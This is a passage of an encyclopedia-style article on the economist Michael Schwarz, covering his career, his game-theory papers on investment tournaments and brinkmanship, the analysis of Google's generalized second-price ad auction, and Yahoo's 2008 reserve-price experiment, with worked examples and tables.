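# Michael Schwarz, economist at Yahoo, Google and Microsoft

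## Training, academic posts and the move to industry

Michael Schwarz is an economist who works on market design, the branch of economics that devises rules for auctions and other markets and predicts how people will act under them. He began as an academic at Harvard, then worked for Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, where he became corporate vice president and chief economist. His best-known paper, published in 2007 with Benjamin Edelman and Michael Ostrovsky, analyses the auctions in which search engines sell advertising. His career is of interest mainly because he worked on those auctions first as an academic explaining how they behaved, and then as an employee of a company that ran them and could change their rules.

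| Dates | Employer | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 – August 2004 | Harvard University | Assistant professor of economics |
| 2004 – 2006 | University of California, Berkeley | Researcher |
| 2006 – August 2012 | Yahoo | Principal research scientist; head of the economics unit at Yahoo Research |
| September 2012 – December 2017 | Google | Posts including chief scientist of Waze and chief economist of Google Cloud |
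| From December 2017 | Microsoft | Corporate vice president and chief economist |

These dates come from The Org's *Michael Schwarz*, a profile on a website of company organisation charts, and other records support most of the years. According to Microsoft's *Microeconomics*, a page about the company's economists, Schwarz received his doctorate in 1999 and began his career at Harvard. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, listed him as a Harvard economist among its fellows for 2003–2004, so he spent much of his last Harvard year at Stanford. By December 2004 his papers gave Berkeley as his affiliation, and in August 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* covered his move to Yahoo. The Org is the only source for the 2012 and 2017 job changes.

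The sources disagree on one point, how long Schwarz worked at Google. Microsoft's biography, *Michael Schwarz*, says six years, while the dates on The Org add up to five and a quarter. The difference may be only that he worked there during six calendar years. The biography also leaves out Berkeley, going straight from Harvard to Yahoo.

### Training and early papers

Schwarz came to economics from physics. He has no undergraduate degree, but took a master's degree in physics at the University of California, Davis, and then a PhD at Stanford's Graduate School of Business.

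At Harvard he wrote about people who compete, bargain or invest without knowing the outcome. *Investment Tournaments* (Schwarz, 2002) describes a class of problems in which it is better to concentrate investment in one option than to spread it. Suppose an employer has two equally able trainees and will promote the better one. The employer has two units of mentoring to give, each of which raises a trainee's ability by one point. Luck then moves each trainee's ability up or down by one point, with equal odds. On average, the better trainee ends up 1.5 points above the starting level if the mentoring is split, and 2 points above it if one trainee gets both units. Concentrating the mentoring does better because any mentoring given to the trainee who isn't promoted is wasted.

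The trainees can also see that whoever pulls ahead early will attract the mentoring, so they have reason to work hardest at the start. Schwarz later developed the paper with the economist Sergei Severinov. *Investment Tournaments* (2009) found that in a broad range of cases the decision-maker should back the most promising alternative in every period. The *Journal of Labor Economics* published their version in 2010.

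### The theory of brinkmanship

In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (2004), Schwarz and Konstantin Sonin asked what a threat is worth when no court or outside power can enforce promises. Sonin was then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the New Economic School in Moscow. The paper opens with a puzzle from the early Cold War, when the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons but got surprisingly little political advantage from it.

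In the model, country A is a potential aggressor and country B is weaker. At every moment, A decides whether to start a war and B decides how fast to pay A for peace. War ends the game and leaves the two countries jointly poorer for good. Schwarz and Sonin look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither country gains by changing its own alone. They also require each strategy to make sense at every point the game could reach, so A cannot win payments with a threat it would not want to carry out when the time came.

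If country A would gain from a war with country B, B can keep the peace by making a steady flow of payments. A holds back because war would end the flow, and B keeps paying because stopping would bring war. A single large payment would fail because it would make A stronger and leave it free to demand more. Schwarz and Sonin prove that if both countries value every extra dollar equally, some flow of payments always keeps the peace, even where the payments themselves make A stronger. B pays just enough at each moment to leave A indifferent between attacking and waiting. The payments rise as A gains strength, but they can level off. In one of their examples, A's expected income after a war is 1 + c/(c + 1), where c is A's income just before it. The payments then climb towards the level b that solves b = 1 + b/(b + 1), which is about 1.62.

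Peace can fail when each further loss hurts more than the last. Schwarz and Sonin construct an example in which war would always give one side, A, an income two units above whatever the other side, B, is paying it. The payments needed to keep A from going to war then grow without limit, so B does better by fighting at once. They see the same logic in Britain's decision to fight Germany and in the refusal of Louis XVI and Nicholas II to share power while there was still time.

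This assumes that A would profit from a war. If war would hurt A as well, the threat is empty, B pays nothing, and blackmail looks impossible. The paper's main result shows how blackmail can still work, illustrated by the case of the Chevalier d'Eon, an eighteenth-century French diplomat in London. D'Eon held secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain and, when ordered home after a feud with the ambassador, demanded money and permission to stay. Publishing the letters would have made d'Eon a despised traitor in both countries, so the French court did not take the demand seriously. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few scraps of the correspondence and vague hints of more. Each hint raised the chance that the English would look for the rest. France gave in, and d'Eon stayed in England with an allowance.

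Schwarz and Sonin model the pamphlet as a public action that leads to war with some probability below one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that war would cost A 10 a year and the tribute is worth 1 a year. A would never start a certain war over a missed payment, because it would lose 10 to punish the loss of 1. But an action with a 5 per cent chance of war has an expected cost of 0.5 and, if it restores the tribute, an expected gain of 0.95, so A is willing to carry out the threat. B knows that A will repeat the action until the money arrives, and that ten repetitions carry a 40 per cent chance of war, so it pays. Schwarz and Sonin show that A can extract almost everything that B would lose in a war.

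A gets its power from being able to divide the harm into small doses. On this account, an air force that can destroy a country piece by piece is more useful in bargaining than a bomb that can only destroy it all at once. A manager who can impose small penalties will likewise get more work out of an employee than one who can only fire them.

The weak point of the argument is A's reason for punishing a missed payment. A risks war because B would stop paying forever if A let one missed payment pass, but this rests on an assumption about how B would interpret A's restraint. Schwarz and Sonin acknowledge that the same game has many other equilibria. In one, B pays nothing. In others, B skips payments on a regular schedule and A regularly risks war in response, a pattern they compare to the Irish Republican Army's campaign and the British government's slow concessions. The theory therefore shows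 that brinkmanship can work but much less about when it will, and the historical cases illustrate the argument without testing it.

The paper came out in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* in 2008. The EconPapers index lists it under Sonin alone, although the draft names both Schwarz and Sonin.

### From Berkeley to Yahoo

By 2008 Schwarz had been at Yahoo for two years. The move is usually described as half accidental. When Paula Tkac, the Atlanta Fed's research director, introduced his *Monday Evening Keynote* at a Federal Reserve conference (Schwarz, 2025), she said he had taken a break from academic life for a Yahoo project and never gone back. She presented this as hearsay, and her account omits his two years at Berkeley.

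The order of the papers suggests that Yahoo hired Schwarz because he was already an expert on the market from which a search company earned its money. The *Michael Schwarz* entry in Causal Claims, an index of economics papers, lists the study of search advertising auctions under 2005, when he was still at Berkeley.

Yahoo was recruiting academics widely at the time. IT World Canada reported that it had hired the sociologist Duncan Watts from Columbia and the economist Preston McAfee from the California Institute of Technology, with McAfee joining as a vice president to lead microeconomics research. The outlet said Yahoo valued specialised research as a source of competitive advantage. Schwarz's time as head of the economics unit is not dated separately, so it is hard to say how his role and McAfee's fitted together.

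The advantage is easy to see in advertising. A search company sets the rules of its own auctions. If it changes a rule, advertisers change their bids, so records of how they bid under the old rule are a poor guide to what they will do next. Auction theory is meant to predict that response.

Schwarz joined Yahoo in 2006, about eight years before economists began moving into the technology sector in large numbers, around 2014. Athey and Luca (2019), in *Economists (and Economics) in Tech Companies*, counted hundreds of economists with doctorates who had joined the sector over the previous five years to work on pricing, strategy, policy and platform design. McAfee, who arrived at Yahoo in 2007, later told the Richmond Fed that acceptance of economists' way of looking at things was "still fairly fragile" at that point.

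Schwarz kept publishing while at Yahoo. The Causal Claims index lists eight of his papers under 2008 and 2009. Several concern matching markets, in which each side has to choose the other, as employers and job candidates do. He also worked on the design of Yahoo's advertising auctions, including their minimum prices.

### Bidding in a second-price auction

Search engines sell several advertising positions in one auction, but the theory starts with the sale of a single item. Two bidders want an item that is worth $10 to one and $4 to the other. In a second-price auction, each bids without seeing the other's bid, and the higher bidder wins but pays the amount of the losing bid. If both bid what the item is worth to them, the $10 bidder wins, pays $4 and comes out $6 ahead.

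The table shows whether the $10 bidder could do better with another bid. It gives the gain in dollars from bidding too low, truthfully and too high against three possible rival bids.

| Rival's bid | Bidding $7 | Bidding $10 | Bidding $13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| $8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $12 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Bidding $10 is never worse than the alternatives, because a bidder's own bid decides only whether it wins, while the rival's bid sets the price. Bidding below $10 therefore never makes the item cheaper, and it loses the item whenever the rival's bid falls between that lower bid and $10, a price the bidder would gladly have paid. Bidding above $10 changes the result only when the rival has also bid more than $10, and then the bidder wins at a loss. For the same reason, the $4 bidder can do no better than to bid $4.

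A way of bidding is a dominant strategy if it is at least as good as any other, whatever the other bidders do. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy here, so neither bidder needs to guess what the other will do. If the winner paid its own bid instead, the $10 bidder would gain nothing by bidding $10. It would want to bid a cent more than its rival, which requires knowing the rival's bid.

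Equilibrium is a weaker idea, requiring only that no bidder can gain by changing its own bid alone. The truthful bids of $10 and $4 are an equilibrium, but so are some strange ones. Suppose the bidder who values the item at $4 bids $12, and the bidder who values it at $10 bids $3. The first bidder wins, pays $3 and gains $1, so it has no reason to change its bid. The second could win only by bidding above $12, and would then pay $12 for something worth $10 to it. These bids are therefore an equilibrium, even though the item goes to the bidder who values it less and the seller collects $3 instead of $4.

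## The 2007 paper on search advertising auctions

Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz's *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* came out in the *American Economic Review* in March 2007. It named and analysed the generalized second-price auction (GSP), which Google had invented. According to Varian and Harris's *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (2014), Google designed the auction in the autumn of 2001, with the engineer Eric Veach as its main architect, and launched it in February 2002. Overture, a search advertising company that became part of Yahoo, then switched to it. By 2005 the auction brought in over 98 per cent of Google's $6.14 billion revenue, yet economists who study auction rules had not examined it.

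### Why the first-price auction was unstable

In the mid-1990s, websites sold advertising by the thousand showings, through individually negotiated contracts that typically started at a few thousand dollars a month. Overture, then called GoTo, began selling ads by the click in 1997. An advertiser chose a keyword and bid an amount per click. In this format, known as the generalized first-price auction, GoTo listed the ads from highest bid to lowest, and each advertiser paid its own bid whenever someone clicked its ad.

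Edelman and colleagues use a small example to show what went wrong. A results page has two advertising positions. The upper one gets 200 clicks an hour and the lower one gets 100. A click is worth $10 to advertiser A, $4 to B and $2 to C. B bids $2.01, just enough to keep C off the page. A then needs to bid only $2.02 for the upper position. B then bids $2.03, A bids $2.04, and so on.

B stops raising its bid when the lower position becomes more profitable. A bid of $3.01 for the upper position would earn B 99 cents on each of 200 clicks, or $198 an hour, while a bid of $2.01 for the lower position earns it $199. So once A reaches $3.00, B drops back to $2.01, A follows it down to $2.02, and the bids start climbing again. No fixed set of bids is an equilibrium, because some bidder can always gain by changing its bid. *Pure-Strategy Equilibrium in the Generalized First-Price Auction* (Ostrovsky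 and Skrzypacz, 2024) recounts how such cycles strained GoTo's servers and lowered its revenue.

The advertiser that reacted fastest had the advantage, so it made sense to pay for software that changed bids automatically. Suppose advertiser A has such software, while B and C can change their bids only once a day. If C bids $2.00, B has no reason to bid more than $2.01, because A's software would immediately outbid B and leave it in the lower position at a higher price. The search company then collects at most $2.02 a click, even if clicks are worth $100 to A and B.

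Schwarz had a more general reason to worry about bidding robots. In *Who Pays When Auction Rules are Bent?*, McAdams and Schwarz (2006) argued that in various settings the seller bears the full cost of buyers' efforts to game an auction. If that is right, the money advertisers spend on bidding robots comes out of the search company's revenue.

### GSP and the VCG mechanism

GSP also ranks advertisers by bid, but each advertiser's price per click is the bid of the advertiser one position below. (Search engines typically add a cent, which the example ignores.) A no longer needs to keep its bid a cent above B's, because it pays only B's bid anyway. If all three advertisers bid their true values, A pays $4 for each of its 200 clicks an hour, or $800, and B pays $2 for each of its 100 clicks, or $200.

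With one position for sale, the generalized second-price auction (GSP) is the ordinary second-price auction, in which truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. This is no longer true of GSP when there are several positions, although Google's advertising materials invoked William Vickrey, the Nobel laureate who first analysed the second-price auction, as if the same theory applied. Truthful bidding remains dominant with several positions in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism (VCG), in which each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the other bidders.

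In the example, if A were absent, B would move up and gain 100 clicks worth $4 each, and C would get onto the page and gain 100 clicks worth $2 each. A's presence therefore costs the other two $600 an hour, so A pays $600 under VCG. B's presence costs C $200, so B pays $200, the same as under GSP. The search company collects $800 an hour under VCG and $1,000 under GSP. For any given set of bids, no advertiser pays less under GSP than under VCG.

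But the bids would not stay the same, because advertisers in GSP can gain by bidding less than their true values. Suppose the lower position gets 199 clicks an hour instead of 100. If everyone bids truthfully, A earns ($10 − $4) × 200 = $1,200 an hour. If A bids $3 instead, it falls to the lower position, pays C's bid of $2 and earns ($10 − $2) × 199 = $1,592. Truthful bidding is therefore not a dominant strategy in GSP, and A needs some idea of the other bids to choose its own. Ostrovsky told Stanford GSB (2006) that unsophisticated bidders can overpay and that sophisticated ones can spend a great deal of time and money trying to beat the system.

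### Where the bids can settle

If advertisers do not bid their true values, the next step is to look for an equilibrium, but GSP has many. Each row below is an equilibrium of the original example, in which the two ad positions get 200 and 100 clicks an hour.

| Bids of A, B and C | A pays per hour | B pays per hour | Total | Locally envy-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $2, $0 | $400 | $0 | $400 | No |
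| $10, $3, $2 | $600 | $200 | $800 | Yes |
| $10, $4, $2 | $800 | $200 | $1,000 | Yes |
| $10, $7, $4 | $1,400 | $400 | $1,800 | Yes |

Edelman and colleagues narrow the set of possible equilibria by considering how advertisers can act against each other. An advertiser can raise its bid to just below that of the advertiser above it, which raises the other's price without changing its own. The most the higher advertiser can do in return is bid slightly below that new bid, which makes the two swap places. If the lower advertiser would welcome the swap, it has a reason to raise its bid, and the bids will not stay where they are.

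An equilibrium is locally envy-free if no advertiser would gain by swapping bids with the advertiser one position above. For the advertiser in position i, the condition is

α_i · s − p_i ≥ α_(i−1) · s − p_(i−1)

where s is that advertiser's value per click, α_i is the number of clicks that position i gets, and p_i is the total payment for the position. The left side is what the advertiser earns now. The right side is what it would earn one position higher, at the price the occupant of that position pays. The first row of the table fails the test because B pays nothing for clicks that would be worth $200 an hour to C.

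The condition sets a minimum price for each position, starting from the bottom of the page. The lower position must cost at least $200 an hour, or C would envy B. The upper position brings 100 extra clicks that are worth $4 each to B, so it must cost at least $400 more, for a total of at least $600. These two minimum prices equal the VCG payments.

Each payment divided by the number of clicks it buys gives the bid that produces it. B must bid $600 ÷ 200 = $3, and C must bid $200 ÷ 100 = $2. A's bid doesn't set anyone's price, so it can be any amount above $3, such as A's true value of $10. B earns ($4 − $2) × 100 = $200 in its current position and would earn ($4 − $3) × 200 = $200 if it swapped with A, so it is indifferent between the two positions.

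By Theorem 1 of the paper, bids constructed in this way always form a locally envy-free equilibrium, in which advertisers get the same positions and make the same payments as they would under VCG if everyone bid truthfully. Every other locally envy-free equilibrium brings the search company at least as much revenue. A company that uses GSP therefore earns at least as much as it would from VCG, if the bids settle at one of these equilibria.

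The proviso matters because the first row of the table is an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, yet it brings in half the VCG revenue. Only the argument about swapping places rules it out. The theorem sets no useful upper limit on revenue, which reaches $1,800 in the last row because B and C bid more than a click is worth to them.

### The generalized English auction

Theorem 1 assumes that advertisers know one another's values. Theorem 2, the paper's main result, drops that assumption and applies to a different auction, the generalized English auction. In this auction, a clock shows a price that rises from zero. Advertisers drop out when they choose, and the price at which each one drops out becomes its bid. The last advertiser remaining gets the top position and pays, per click, the price at which the previous advertiser dropped out. The others get the lower positions in the same way, under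 the GSP payment rule.

Suppose that i advertisers remain and the last to leave did so at a price of b_(i+1). An advertiser that leaves now gets position i and pays b_(i+1) per click. If it waits and a rival leaves first, it can get position i − 1 at roughly the price on the clock. It should leave when the two are equally good, which happens at the price

p = s − (α_i / α_(i−1)) · (s − b_(i+1))

With three advertisers and two positions, the first to leave gets no clicks, so while all three remain, each is willing to stay until the clock reaches its value. C leaves at $2. The lower position now costs $2 a click and brings half as many clicks as the upper one, so B leaves at $4 − ½ × ($4 − $2) = $3. A would have stayed longer, so it wins the upper position at $3 a click. The auction ends with the $3 and $2 bids that reproduce the VCG payments.

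The rule also shows how far below their true values advertisers should bid when the positions get nearly the same number of clicks. If the lower position gets 199 clicks, B drops out at about $2.01, because moving up would bring it only one extra click. A then pays $402 an hour for the upper position, compared with $800 if everyone had bid truthfully.

Theorem 2 shows that this is the only equilibrium in which an advertiser's drop-out price changes smoothly with its value. Each advertiser gets the same position and payoff as under VCG. No advertiser would want to change its strategy even if it learned the others' values beforehand, so advertisers don't have to guess how those values are distributed. The rule is not a dominant strategy, however, because it is only sure to be best if the other advertisers also follow it.

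No search engine runs such a clock. Edelman and colleagues present it as a simplified picture of how bids might converge, much as economists imagine an auctioneer adjusting prices until supply meets demand. Real advertisers can lower their bids as well as raise them, and they do not all start from zero at the same time. Theorem 2 makes the VCG outcome more plausible than the other equilibria, but testing whether real bids reach it requires data.

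### Varian's parallel result

Hal Varian, a Berkeley economist who also worked with Google, found the same equilibria independently and called them symmetric Nash equilibria. He first set out the result in *Position Auctions* in December 2005, about four months after the date on an early draft by Edelman and colleagues. Each paper describes the other as independent work.

Varian also gave bidders a reason to choose the lowest of these equilibria. An advertiser might overtake the one above it by accident, so it can bid the highest amount that would leave it no worse off if that happened. For B in the example, that amount is $3. At worst, B would move up and pay just under $3 a click, and it would still earn $200 an hour.

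The theory also implies that, at a symmetric equilibrium, the cost of each extra click must rise towards the top of the page. Otherwise, some advertiser would be passing up cheap clicks to buy expensive ones. Varian tested this on a random sample of 2,425 Google auctions from one day, each with at least five ads. Where the pattern failed, he calculated how far Google's measures of ad quality would have to change to restore it. The average change was 5.8 per cent and the median 4.8 per cent, which he considered a reasonably good fit.

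This is decent evidence about the shape of prices but weak evidence about the equilibrium behind them. Nobody can observe what a click is worth to an advertiser, so the values used in the test have to be inferred from the prices. All four sets of bids in the table above would pass the test, including the first, which is not locally envy-free. The test therefore cannot show that Google earned what it would have under VCG, or even at least that much.

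### How well the assumptions hold

Both papers treat bids as settled. Several researchers, including Edelman and Ostrovsky, had already found bids and rankings that kept fluctuating under both GSP and the first-price rule.

The assumption that advertisers know one another's values is easier to defend than it looks. Yahoo showed advertisers their rivals' bids. Google did not, but Varian points out that it reported clicks hour by hour, so an advertiser could experiment for a few days and get good estimates of how many clicks different bids would bring.

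A bigger difficulty is that one bid usually covers many different auctions. An advertiser that bids on "dog food" may also enter auctions for "pet food", where it faces different rivals and a click is worth a different amount. Under VCG, the advertiser can simply bid the average value of a click. Varian and Harris show that GSP handles this neatly only if the advertisers finish in the same order in every auction.

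The model also assumes that a click is worth the same in every position. For this, Edelman and colleagues rely on a 2004 study by Nico Brooks, which found only moderate differences in how often people bought after clicking on ads in different positions. In Athey and Ellison's *Position Auctions with Consumer Search*, by contrast, consumers infer firms' quality and use this to decide where to look, so the value of a position depends on how people search. Changing the auction's rules could then change the value of the positions, a possibility the 2007 model excludes.

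Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz challenged the 2007 paper in 2024. Google ranks ads by the bid multiplied by a quality score, which began as an estimate of how likely people are to click on the ad. The 2007 results still hold if each advertiser's score is fixed, but in practice the score varies from one search to the next, since an ad may appeal to women in New York and not to men in San Francisco. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz show that this variation can make a first-price auction stable. Bidding one cent more than a rival then only slightly raises an advertiser's chance of getting the higher position, so advertisers have little reason to keep outbidding each other as they did on GoTo.

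Their basic model has two advertisers who each value a click at $1, and quality scores drawn at random for every search. If the lower position is 70 per cent as visible as the upper one, both advertisers bid about 18 cents, and the first-price auction earns over 60 per cent more than GSP. The model is deliberately simple. When the scores become predictable, the stable equilibrium disappears, and when advertisers value clicks differently, the comparison of revenues is less clear. The 2007 explanation of GoTo's troubles still holds, because GoTo ranked ads by bid alone, but it does not apply to every auction in which advertisers pay their own bids.

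### Recognition and use since 2007

The paper won the Game Theory Society's 2013 prize for the decade's best paper linking game theory and computer science. In 2018 it received a Test of Time Award from the Association for Computing Machinery's group on electronic commerce, for older work with a lasting influence on research or applications.

The paper also suggested that search engines had not switched to VCG because it was hard to explain and because advertisers might be slow to raise their bids to their true values, which would cost the search engine money in the meantime. Varian and Harris later confirmed that Google had seriously considered VCG in the summer of 2002. Google shelved it partly for these reasons and partly because GSP was growing so fast that it took up the engineers' attention. In late 2012, Google introduced a version of VCG for ads that it matches to the text of web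 pages.

GSP remains the standard for search advertising. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz report that Google's search engine and most others use it, as do Amazon, Booking and Instacart for the ads on their own sites. By contrast, Google's AdSense, which places ads on other publishers' sites, has moved to a first-price auction, and Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining second price* that display advertising moved away from second-price rules in 2018–2019.

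Bidding has also changed. Google's Smart Bidding, which Osmundson (2026) discusses in *Google Clarifies Smart Bidding Update After Advertiser Concerns*, is software that chooses bids for the advertisers that use it, aiming to meet their targets for costs or returns. In the 2007 model, advertisers choose their own bids and the search company only applies the rules.

The model also leaves out the search company's control over prices. It sets the reserve price, the lowest price at which the company will sell an ad, to zero, although real search engines set one above zero. In August 2024 a federal court found that Google had profitably raised its prices for search text ads substantially above the competitive level, a ruling quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*.

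## The reserve price experiment at Yahoo

Until 2008 Yahoo's search auctions had the same reserve price for every keyword, 10 cents a click. The company had arrived at this minimum by trial and error, raising it from 1 cent in 1998 to 5 cents in 2001 and 10 cents in 2003. According to auction theory, each keyword should have its own minimum, depending on what its clicks were worth to advertisers. Two years after Schwarz joined, Yahoo tested this on more than 460,000 keywords.

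### The best reserve price

Suppose a seller has one item and one possible buyer, and doesn't know the buyer's value. Let F(r) be the probability that the value is below r, and f(r) the density at r, which measures how common values close to r are. If the seller raises the reserve price r by a cent, it earns an extra cent whenever the buyer still buys, which happens with probability 1 − F(r). But it loses the whole price r if the buyer's value lies within that cent, and the chance of this is proportional to f(r). The gain and the loss balance when

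r = (1 − F(r)) / f(r)

Roger Myerson derived this rule for auctions in 1981, as did John Riley and William Samuelson. It assumes that bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the distribution is regular enough for the equation to have one solution. The best reserve doesn't depend on the number of bidders. A small change in the reserve matters only when all but one of the bidders have values below it, and adding bidders changes the chances of a gain and a loss in the same proportion.

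If values are spread evenly from $0 to $2, then F(r) = r/2 and f(r) = 1/2. The rule becomes r = 2 − r, so the best reserve is $1. The table shows its effect in a second-price auction with two bidders.

| Bidders' values | Probability | Average revenue, no reserve | Average revenue, $1 reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below $1 | 1/4 | $0.33 | $0 |
| One below, one above | 1/2 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Both above $1 | 1/4 | $1.33 | $1.33 |
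| All cases | 1 | $0.67 | $0.83 |

With the reserve, the seller loses some low-priced sales but gets a higher price when only one bidder's value is above the reserve. Expected revenue rises by 25 per cent. With six bidders, the same reserve adds less than a third of 1 per cent, because the second-highest value is usually already above $1.

Economists had good reasons to doubt that reserve prices mattered much in practice. Researchers who studied real auctions kept finding reserves well below the theoretical optimum, and Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer had shown that, when a single item is for sale, attracting one more bidder is worth more to the seller than setting the best reserve.

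### From one item to several positions

Edelman and Schwarz showed in *Optimal Auction Design and Equilibrium Selection in Sponsored Search Auctions* that the same rule gives the best reserve for search advertising. Finding the best auction for several different items is in general an unsolved problem. Search advertising is easier because one number, an advertiser's value per click, determines what every position is worth to that advertiser. Edelman and Schwarz could therefore reuse Myerson's argument, replacing the probability of winning with the expected number of clicks. The best reserve doesn't depend on the number of positions or on how quickly clicks fall off down the page.

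Their result also narrows the range of equilibria that the 2007 paper left open. If advertisers start out not knowing one another's values, there is a maximum average revenue that any auction can earn. With the reserve price at its best level, every locally envy-free equilibrium except the one with the lowest revenue would exceed that maximum, so Edelman and Schwarz rule the others out.

Reserve prices matter far more when there are several positions. Suppose the upper position gets 100 clicks and the lower one 70, and two advertisers have values per click spread evenly from $0 to $2. Without a reserve, both are sure of at least 70 clicks, so they compete only for the other 30, and the search company earns $20 on average. With a $1 reserve it earns $95. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2009), the draft paper on the Yahoo experiment, uses an example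 with the same proportions, in which the best reserve still adds 45 per cent to revenue with six bidders.

### How Yahoo set the new reserves

To apply the rule, Yahoo needed the distribution of advertisers' values for each keyword, but it could see only their bids. Advertisers in GSP generally bid less than their values, so Yahoo had to estimate the distribution of values from the bids.

Over several weeks, Yahoo recorded the average number of advertisers on each keyword, the average bid and the spread of the bids. It left out the highest bid, which sets nobody's price and so reveals little about the bidder's value. It then assumed that values follow a lognormal distribution, in which a few values are much higher than the rest. Yahoo simulated many combinations of mean, spread and number of potential advertisers, drawing several hundred sets of values for each and calculating the resulting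 bids in the generalized English auction of the 2007 paper. It picked the combination whose results came closest to the recorded figures. It had to estimate the number of potential advertisers because those with values below 10 cents had never been able to bid.

For simplicity, the procedure treated all ads as equally likely to attract clicks and used a single estimate of how clicks decline down the page. It also did not account for the possibility that advertisers would bid less once they realised that their bids would determine future reserves. Ostrovsky and Schwarz argue that this effect is small when a keyword has enough bidders.

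The median keyword had an estimated best reserve price of 20 cents. For a quarter of keywords it was 37 cents or more, and for a tenth it was at least 72 cents. If the estimates were right, the old minimum was too low for almost 90 per cent of the sample.

Yahoo moved only part of the way towards these figures. For most keywords it randomly chose a weight of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 and set

new reserve = weight × estimated best reserve + (1 − weight) × 10 cents

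With a weight of 0.5, a keyword whose best reserve was 37 cents got a new one of 23.5 cents. In a simulation of such a keyword with six advertisers, this cautious reserve earned 96 per cent of the maximum revenue, compared with 86 per cent for a 10-cent reserve. Setting the reserve too high by the same margin could lose considerably more revenue. Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest that this may partly explain why sellers elsewhere keep their reserves low.

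Yahoo then adjusted each advertiser's reserve price based on its quality score, so that ads likely to attract more clicks had a lower minimum price. This was consistent with how Yahoo already ranked and priced ads, but it departed from the theoretical optimum.

### What happened to revenue

The sample left out keywords with very few bidders or searches. Yahoo randomly assigned 438,632 keywords to the new reserves and kept 23,016 at 10 cents as a control group. The control group was only 5 per cent of the sample, partly because a smaller pilot had suggested that leaving keywords at 10 cents would cost the company money. Yahoo also wanted large treatment groups to compare the three weights, though it found no systematic difference between them.

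Ostrovsky and Schwarz compared 30 days in May and June 2008, before the change, with 30 days in August, after the new reserves had taken full effect. They compared the change in revenue per keyword in the treatment group with the change in the control group. By this simple measure, the new reserves raised revenue by 12.85 per cent, but the estimate was very imprecise (p = 0.09). Removing a single keyword from the control group lowered the estimate to about 8 per cent.

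But the number of searches changed greatly between the two periods. Searches for Father's Day and the basketball play-offs fell sharply, while those for the Beijing Olympics rose sharply. Ostrovsky and Schwarz therefore calculated the change in revenue per search for each keyword and multiplied it by the number of searches before the experiment. This correction is sensible because people searching the web don't know the reserve price. It reduced the estimated gain to 2.71 per cent, with a t-statistic of 4.73, which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 3.8 per cent.

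The effect varied a great deal between keywords. The intervals in the table below follow from the draft's t-statistics.

| Keywords | Share of revenue before the change | Effect on revenue | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 searches a day | 19% | −2.2% | −4.0% to −0.4% |
| At least 10 searches a day | 81% | +3.3% | +0.5% to +6.1% |
| Best reserve below 20 cents | 7% | −9.2% | −10.8% to −7.6% |
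| Best reserve 20 cents or more | 93% | +3.8% | +2.4% to +5.2% |
| Fewer than 5.5 advertisers on average | 14% | +10.1% | +7.4% to +12.8% |
| At least 5.5 advertisers on average | 86% | +2.5% | +1.2% to +3.9% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the theory, which predicts that reserve prices matter most where there are few bidders. The losses are harder to reconcile with it. Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest that advertisers may have bid carelessly on rarely searched keywords, or that the estimates of the advertisers' values for those keywords were poor.

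They point to the quality adjustment to explain the loss on keywords with a low best reserve. If Yahoo raised a keyword's reserve from 10 to 12 cents, an advertiser with a very good ad could have a personal minimum below 10 cents and pay less than before. These keywords brought in so little money that the loss barely affected the total. Leaving them at 10 cents would have added about 0.6 percentage points to the overall gain.

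The theory predicted the direction of the change better than its size. In the draft's simulation of a keyword with a best reserve of 37 cents and six advertisers, raising the reserve from 10 to 23.5 cents increases revenue by about 12 per cent. In the experiment, revenue from keywords with a best reserve of 20 cents or more rose only 3.8 per cent. The comparison is rough, because these keywords varied and many had more than six advertisers, but the gap is wide.

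All these estimates come from the draft of December 2009. The figure of almost 3 per cent soon circulated, for instance in *Reserve prices in ad auctions* (2010), a post on a market design blog. The *Journal of Political Economy* did not publish the paper until 2023. In the abstract of the published version, *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2023) again conclude that revenues "increased substantially". Neither abstract gives a percentage, so their agreement covers the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

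### Claims about Yahoo's earnings

The experiment measured revenue from selected keywords over one month. The claims about its value to Yahoo as a whole come from people at the company or from Schwarz's side.

The most quoted comment on the new reserve prices is by Sue Decker, then Yahoo's president, on the earnings call of October 2008. According to the *Yahoo! Q3 Earnings Call Transcript* (2008), Decker said that revenue per search in the United States had risen 11 per cent in a year because of several product upgrades. She called market reserve pricing, the company's name for the new system, "probably the most significant" of these. She also credited better choices about which ads to show and how to display them. Edelman and Schwarz later left out "probably" and called reserve prices the "most significant" cause of the rise. They also wrongly described Decker as chief executive, a post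 that Jerry Yang held.

The 11 per cent increase in Decker's statement also reflected other upgrades, and the experiment's estimate for reserve prices alone is about a quarter of that. The estimate could still be consistent with Decker's ranking if the other upgrades each contributed less, but Decker gave no breakdown.

According to Microsoft's biography of Schwarz, the reserve price work "had a noticeable impact on overall company earnings". A rough calculation makes this plausible. Fortune's *At Yahoo job cuts are the good news* (2008) put Yahoo's search revenue for the quarter at $438 million. If the new reserves had raised all of it by 2.7 per cent, they would account for about $12 million. Most of that would have been profit, because collecting higher prices costs a search company almost nothing. For comparison, Yahoo reported adjusted operating cash flow of $447 million that quarter.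 The true figure for the reserves could be higher or lower, because the $438 million included countries without the new reserves and left out revenue from partner sites.

Ostrovsky and Schwarz wrote of potential gains of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, meaning gains across the whole search advertising market. Edelman and Schwarz had earlier put that market at around $10 billion a year, and 2.7 per cent of that is $270 million.

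### Who pays

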